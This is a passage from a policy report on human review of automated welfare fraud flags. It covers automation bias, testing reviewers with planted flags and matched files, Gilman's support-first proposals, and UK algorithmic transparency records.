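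Ordinary administrative law can fill some of this gap. Dutch law generally lets agencies automate decisions that involve no profiling. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an agency is profiling people if it selects everyone above a certain amount because such people tend to pose a risk, but not if it applies a legal rate above that amount.

Even without profiling, the authority expects an agency to consider relevant information it already holds, including information that favours the claimant. If the computer may be unable to do that, a person has to look at the case. The authority also wants people to have a chance to respond before an agency demands a surprising or relatively large sum that could force them into irreversible steps. Under these rules, an agency with the woman's leaving letter in its files could not let a computer determine her April wages from the payroll return alone.

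## Designs for human review that protect innocent claimants

European and British rules on automated decisions rely on officials to catch the computer's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks most officials cannot do this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

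People are bad at judging when a computer is wrong, so they often override good advice and follow bad advice. Green cites London police, who believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were right. When American judges override risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, which makes it hard for the same staff to spot its bad predictions during review.

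Green also complains that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the detective.

### Testing the reviewer along with the tool

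Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool before using it. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, then how much discretion the decision needs and how much it can trust the tool.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people, using the tool where research shows it helps | Only people |
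| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, using the tool where research shows it helps |

Calculating a benefit from confirmed wages belongs in the left column of this table, while deciding whether someone meant to deceive the agency belongs in the right.

An agency that wants people to work with the tool would have to show that they do so successfully. It would test the combination with members of the public, which is cheap, and then with its own staff. It would then publish the results and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models the approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

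Amsterdam came close to this with Smart Check, which it tested, discussed with benefit recipients and dropped. But approval is only reliable if the people giving it are properly informed. An Australian cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that never mentioned income averaging.

Green's evidence also applies better to predictions than to facts. A judge cannot find out today whether a defendant will offend next year, but a caseworker can phone an employer, ask about April's wages and get information the computer lacked. Green acknowledges that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, who had access to the original records, corrected many faulty scores. His critique therefore applies most strongly to reviews in which an official looks at little more than the flag.

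Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), largely accepts Green's critique and asks who should oversee the overseers. He distinguishes officials who can change a decision before it takes effect from auditors and appeal bodies who can only correct it later. Either group may lack the skill for the job or have a reason to do it badly, so he proposes that institutions distrust both by default. Institutions would have to prove that their reviewers are competent, publish the results, let people challenge failures, involve several people in decisions, limit each overseer's powers and rotate auditors.

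Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who must move on after a few years has less reason to please the agency, but also less time to learn its systems. Laux notes that two people are too few for their errors to cancel out, while larger groups can reinforce their members' mistakes. Assigning three reviewers to every case of a late payslip would cost too much, but an agency could afford them for the few cases that end in a fraud penalty.

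### Checks before the claimant hears anything

An independent record can clear a flag without the claimant knowing about it. The second source must not be copied from the first, and it must be likely to contain information about the person. HMRC's payroll check was independent, but it was unlikely to contain anything about parents who had no job. School attendance records would probably have provided more evidence of where those families lived. Every extra search takes staff time and intrudes further on an honest family, so it makes sense to start with the least intrusive source and stop once it settles the question. A missing entry should count against the claimant only if the source would normally have one.

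The agency's computer should record an unchecked flag as unverified, with its source and date, for example "payroll return shows wages in April, not yet verified". Separate fields would record whether the entry is right, whether it caused an overpayment and whether the claimant meant to deceive. If only a named official can fill in these fields, and a blank field cannot trigger a debt or a penalty, a missed deadline can no longer become a finding of fraud, as it did in Michigan.

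This is mostly a one-off software cost. It would also have helped the Dutch debt collectors who misread the "1x1" tick box as proof of fraud, but it would not help claimants whose agency instructs officials to enter "intentional" whenever someone fails to reply.

### Paying until there is a finding

If an agency keeps paying during a review, it bears the cost of its own delays and has a reason to avoid them. For example, HMRC had found about 9,300 people ineligible in its first child benefit rollout by July 2026. Paying each of them for another four weeks would have cost about £1.0 million if they all had one child, or £1.7 million if they all had two. That is less than 3% of the £60 million HMRC expected to save. About 14,400 eligible people would also have had four weeks to reply before losing any money.

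Continuing payments during a review can hurt claimants who made an honest mistake, because they may have to repay more. In this example, the extra debt would be £108 for one child or £180 for two. An agency could agree not to recover these payments from anyone who replied on time and had not acted dishonestly.

The case for paying first is weaker when the agency has never confirmed the claimant's identity. A thief using a stolen name may disappear after one payment, so a brief hold on a new claim can be reasonable. Here too, the agency should have a deadline by which it must pay or explain what it has found.

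### What the reviewer sees and writes down

Other agencies could copy Britain's safeguard for Universal Credit advances. Reviewers do not see the risk score, and some of their cases are low-risk claims included as controls. Reviewing these controls takes staff time, most of it spent on correct claims.

Control cases may also keep reviewers competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee AI through practice, and that AI increasingly deprives them of that practice. A caseworker who sees only suspicious claims could similarly forget what an ordinary claim looks like.

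When a data match flags a claim, a reviewer cannot check the matched entry, such as one about April's wages, without seeing it. The agency should therefore show her the entry and its source but leave out any score or label such as "high risk".

Before deciding, the reviewer should write down what supports the flag, what contradicts it and where they looked. They should also attach the documents, because they may misremember the evidence, as pilots in cockpit experiments did when they recalled warning signs that had never appeared. The notes take a few minutes per case, and staff under pressure may start pasting in the same sentences, so someone has to read a sample of them.

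Clearing a flag should take no more forms or signatures than upholding it, unlike in Allegheny County, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. If one outcome has to be harder to reach, it should be a fraud penalty, because wrongly imposing one usually does more harm than missing a small overpayment.

### Targets and planted flags

Mark Cheeseman, who runs Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority, told a Public Accounts Committee hearing in January 2026 that his organisation agrees annual targets with departments for the fraud and error they will prevent or recover, with the aim of increasing the total every year. Any measure of savings risks leading staff to accuse innocent people if it counts money as saved as soon as an official stops a benefit, though nobody at the hearing suggested that these targets have this effect.

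An agency can reduce the risk by counting savings only after the appeal deadline has passed and subtracting any findings it later reverses. It should also give staff credit for underpayments they discover. Members of parliament found that British claimants had been underpaid by £4 billion, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. In *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, Dunton (2026) reports that the Public Accounts Committee said in February 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions' plans gave too little attention to officials' own mistakes.

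Managers could judge reviewers by re-examining a random sample of their decisions, including the flags they cleared. This is slower and more expensive than counting closed cases. Managers should set caseloads according to how long a proper check takes, including the time it takes an employer to call back.

An agency could measure how often reviewers uphold false accusations by planting flags it knows are false. It would copy files from claims it has already verified, add a false flag to each copy, and mix the copies into the ordinary work. If reviewers upheld 30 of 200 planted flags, the estimated failure rate would be 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The copies must never affect a real claimant's payments, and someone has to stand in for the employer so that reviewers who phone to check get an answer. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests,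 and they will probably resent them less if managers use the results to fix the process before blaming anyone.

### Measuring how much a label sways reviewers

An agency can catch a bad decision by planting a fraud flag on a file, but it can't tell from that decision alone whether the flag caused it, because the reviewer might have reached the same conclusion without the flag. To measure how much reviewers defer to flags, the agency has to compare decisions on the same file with and without one.

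Suppose an agency takes 400 old cases that its tool had flagged. Later evidence has shown that 300 of the claims were correct and 100 were wrong. The agency removes that evidence from the files and makes two copies of each, one labelled "flagged by computer" and one with no label. Two reviewers, chosen at random, each judge one copy.

| | Adverse findings without the label | Adverse findings with the label | Increase |
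|---|---|---|---|
| 300 correct claims | 18 (6%) | 42 (14%) | 24 |
| 100 wrong claims | 30 (30%) | 42 (42%) | 12 |
| All 400 claims | 48 (12%) | 84 (21%) | 36 |

The label raises adverse findings by 9 percentage points, or 75%. If the two reviewers disagreed on 68 of the files, the true increase is probably between about 5 and 13 points.

A flag can be useful evidence, so extra suspicion is not necessarily bias. But the tool flagged all 400 of these claims, so the label cannot help a reviewer tell the correct ones from the wrong ones and only makes her more likely to find against claimants. Two-thirds of the additional adverse findings are against people whose claims were correct, and the share of adverse findings that are correct falls from 63% to 50%.

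If the agency reviewed 10,000 similar flags a year, reviewers who saw the label would make about 600 more false findings and catch about 300 more wrong claims. Managers could then decide whether to hide the label. They could also add a third copy that attributes the flag to a colleague's tip. If the tip had the same effect as the computer label, the problem would be suspicion in general, not automation bias.

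*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that automation bias is hard to prove in a real system because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Comparing decisions on matched files with and without the label partly solves this problem, because the difference shows the label's effect even when the truth is unknown. The agency still needs verified cases to tell how many of the extra findings are false.

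The test cases may not be typical, because cases with a settled answer are often ones that somebody appealed or investigated thoroughly. Reviewers will also take more care if they recognise a test file, so the agency should mix these files into the normal workload. It should record each reviewer's decision and whether she asks for more evidence.

### Using what the claimant knows

The claimant may be the only person who knows immediately why a record is wrong. She can help only if the agency tells her which entry it is relying on, where it came from and how it affects her benefit. She then needs a simple way to reply, such as "I left on 14 March and can send my leaving letter". HMRC instead used a set of 73 questions, which left parents who had missed a flight with no simple way to explain.

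When an agency corrects a record, it should also send the correction to whoever supplied the record, or the same mistake may produce another flag next month. Answering claimants takes staff, and some records contain other people's personal details, which the agency may have to redact. The agency can explain the facts in a claimant's case without publishing the cut-offs it uses for everyone.

People who claim benefits can also improve a tool before anyone uses it. Gilman reports that some American states treat many unemployment claims from one address as a sign of fraud. Those claims could come from a criminal gang, but they could also come from a homeless shelter or a home shared by several generations.

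### Approving the process again when it changes

A pilot tests the data, the staff, the form and the order of the checks together. If managers change any of them, the pilot's hit rate may no longer apply. One named official should have to approve each change in writing, after asking how it would affect eligible claimants. The agency should then try the change on a small batch of cases first.

Such a batch causes a few weeks' delay and postpones some savings, but HMRC could have learned a great deal from one. In its pilot, payroll records cleared 13% of the travel matches, or about 63 in every 500. In the rollout, they eventually cleared 22%, or about 112 in every 500. The simpler, more lenient check that HMRC used by then may explain part of the difference, but a gap that large in the first week would have been a good reason to pause and investigate. The hit rate would have been a poor early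 warning, because HMRC took months to close the cases of people who did not reply.

### Gilman's "support-first" approach

These designs mostly concern what happens after a flag. Gilman wants governments to change their assumptions earlier, from a "fraud-first" presumption to a "support-first" one that treats claimants as people who need help. She makes eight proposals:

1. Stop using the word "fraud" until a human adjudicator has found that the claimant probably intended it.
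2. Simplify the rules and forms that lead people into mistakes.
3. Draft benefit rules so that programmers can turn them into code accurately.
4. Test fraud-detection tools before they affect anyone.
5. Publish how many people the tools accuse, how many accusations fail and which groups they fall on.
6. Set binding standards for accuracy, fairness and privacy, which claimants can enforce and agencies write into their contracts.
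7. Involve claimants and their advocates in designing the tools.
8. Have trained people decide about possible overpayments, and supervise them.

The first proposal would have made the biggest difference in Michigan, where many people had received too much money without intending to deceive anyone. The third might have prevented some coding errors there, but even code that accurately followed the agency's rules would have treated a missed deadline as fraud.

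Gilman also wants vendors to pay a penalty when accusations prove meritless. This would give vendors a reason to test their products, but it would be unfair to a company that had warned the agency about the rule it was ordered to code. The penalty might also encourage vendors to make accusations harder to overturn, so an independent body would have to count the meritless ones.

Her argument for simpler rules is easier to accept. She cites research finding that simplifying benefit processes does not increase fraud. She also cites the policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who compare benefit agencies with credit card companies. These companies tolerate some fraud because stopping all of it would make their service unusable. Benefit agencies, whether or not they admit it, make the same kind of trade-off.

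### What Britain discloses about its tools

Claimants need to know that a tool exists before they can question it. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government bodies to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026) found large gaps. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud 'underdeveloped', say MPs* (2026) reports that the number of records had grown from 33 a year earlier to 125, of which only 11 mentioned fraud. The science department, which runs the scheme, admitted that some expected records were missing. Computer Weekly reports that only two of the 11 dated from 2026, both from the data protection regulator.

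The committee asked the science department to make sure that every government body complied. In May 2026 HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* accepted this and marked it "implemented", with more than 130 records online. That was premature, because the department had covered the tools it knew of in March 2025 only in government departments, not in the many public bodies attached to them. The department also allows exemptions for sensitive tools, including those used to detect fraud.

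The government refused to publish each department's fraud targets, arguing that departments set more ambitious ones in private. At the January hearing, Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, raised the concern that disclosure might show fraudsters where the government was concentrating its efforts. Both concerns have some merit, but neither justifies hiding how many flags were wrong. Fraudsters would learn little from an annual false-positive rate, though they could readily exploit the exact sum that triggers a check.

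The committee's main complaint was that government used data analytics too little, and transparency was a small part of what it wanted. It cited possible savings of up to £6 billion a year, though Emran Mian, the science department's most senior official, told the January hearing that the figure was an illustration, not a target. The government also agreed to review by March 2027 whether the law unduly limits such work. Claimants may therefore face more of these tools before the public records are complete.

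### Slower recovery, organised fraud and staff time

Careful review delays the recovery of overpayments, and some of the money will be lost. But each week of checking adds at most a week's benefit to the overpayment, and nothing if the claimant has stopped claiming. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, says in Civil Service World's *Departments 'must get better at using data analytics to combat fraud'* that preventing wrong payments is much more cost-effective than detecting them later. Correcting a wage record early can prevent both a wrong payment and a wrong accusation.

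Organised fraud is a better reason to act quickly, because criminals can file thousands of claims before anyone reads one. Agencies can respond quickly with identity and bank account checks that few honest claimants will fail. Delaying every claim is wasteful. Gilman describes how the US Social Security Administration introduced AI checks, with a three-day delay, on claims made by phone after officials alleged that 40% of them were fraudulent. The agency found two probable frauds in 110,000 claims, then dropped the delay but kept the checks.

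Officials can also be too cautious about pursuing fraud. In Minnesota, where criminals stole from several welfare programmes, Gilman cites findings that officials failed to act on complaints partly because they feared being sued. Protections for claimants should make it easy to start an investigation but hard to impose a penalty before it is finished.

Checking flags takes staff time, but so do complaints and appeals. In the earlier example, an independent record check on 6,500 flags spared 3,920 people with correct claims from a false accusation. At 20 minutes a flag, the check would take about 2,170 hours. It would save staff time overall if each false accusation it prevented would otherwise have taken more than 33 minutes of calls, letters and appeals. This comparison leaves out both the 160 wrong claims that the check lets through and the harm a false accusation does to the claimant.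 Britain already plans to hire up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, according to the October 2026 answer recorded by UK Parliament, and some of them could do these checks.

### When not to use a tool

Human review cannot make up for a tool that measures the wrong thing. Robodebt's income averages would not have proved that anyone owed a debt, no matter how many officials had approved them. A risk score also cannot show that a claimant lied, so an agency may use it to choose which claims to check but not to decide that someone committed fraud.

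Green argues that some uses should be banned even if the tool is accurate, because they violate people's rights. He also says that managers who expect staff to override a tool constantly should improve it or stop using it. Gilman would rule out any benefits tool that is too complicated to explain. That may exclude some models that predict well, but a claimant who cannot find out why the agency suspects her has little chance of correcting a mistake.

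An agency should drop a tool that does no better than random selection or the agency's existing staff once the harm to people wrongly flagged is counted. If the agency has no independent evidence to check the flags against, it should use them only to ask questions, and not change a claimant's benefit unless it finds such evidence. If its trained staff can check 200 flags a week, it should set the tool to produce no more than 200.
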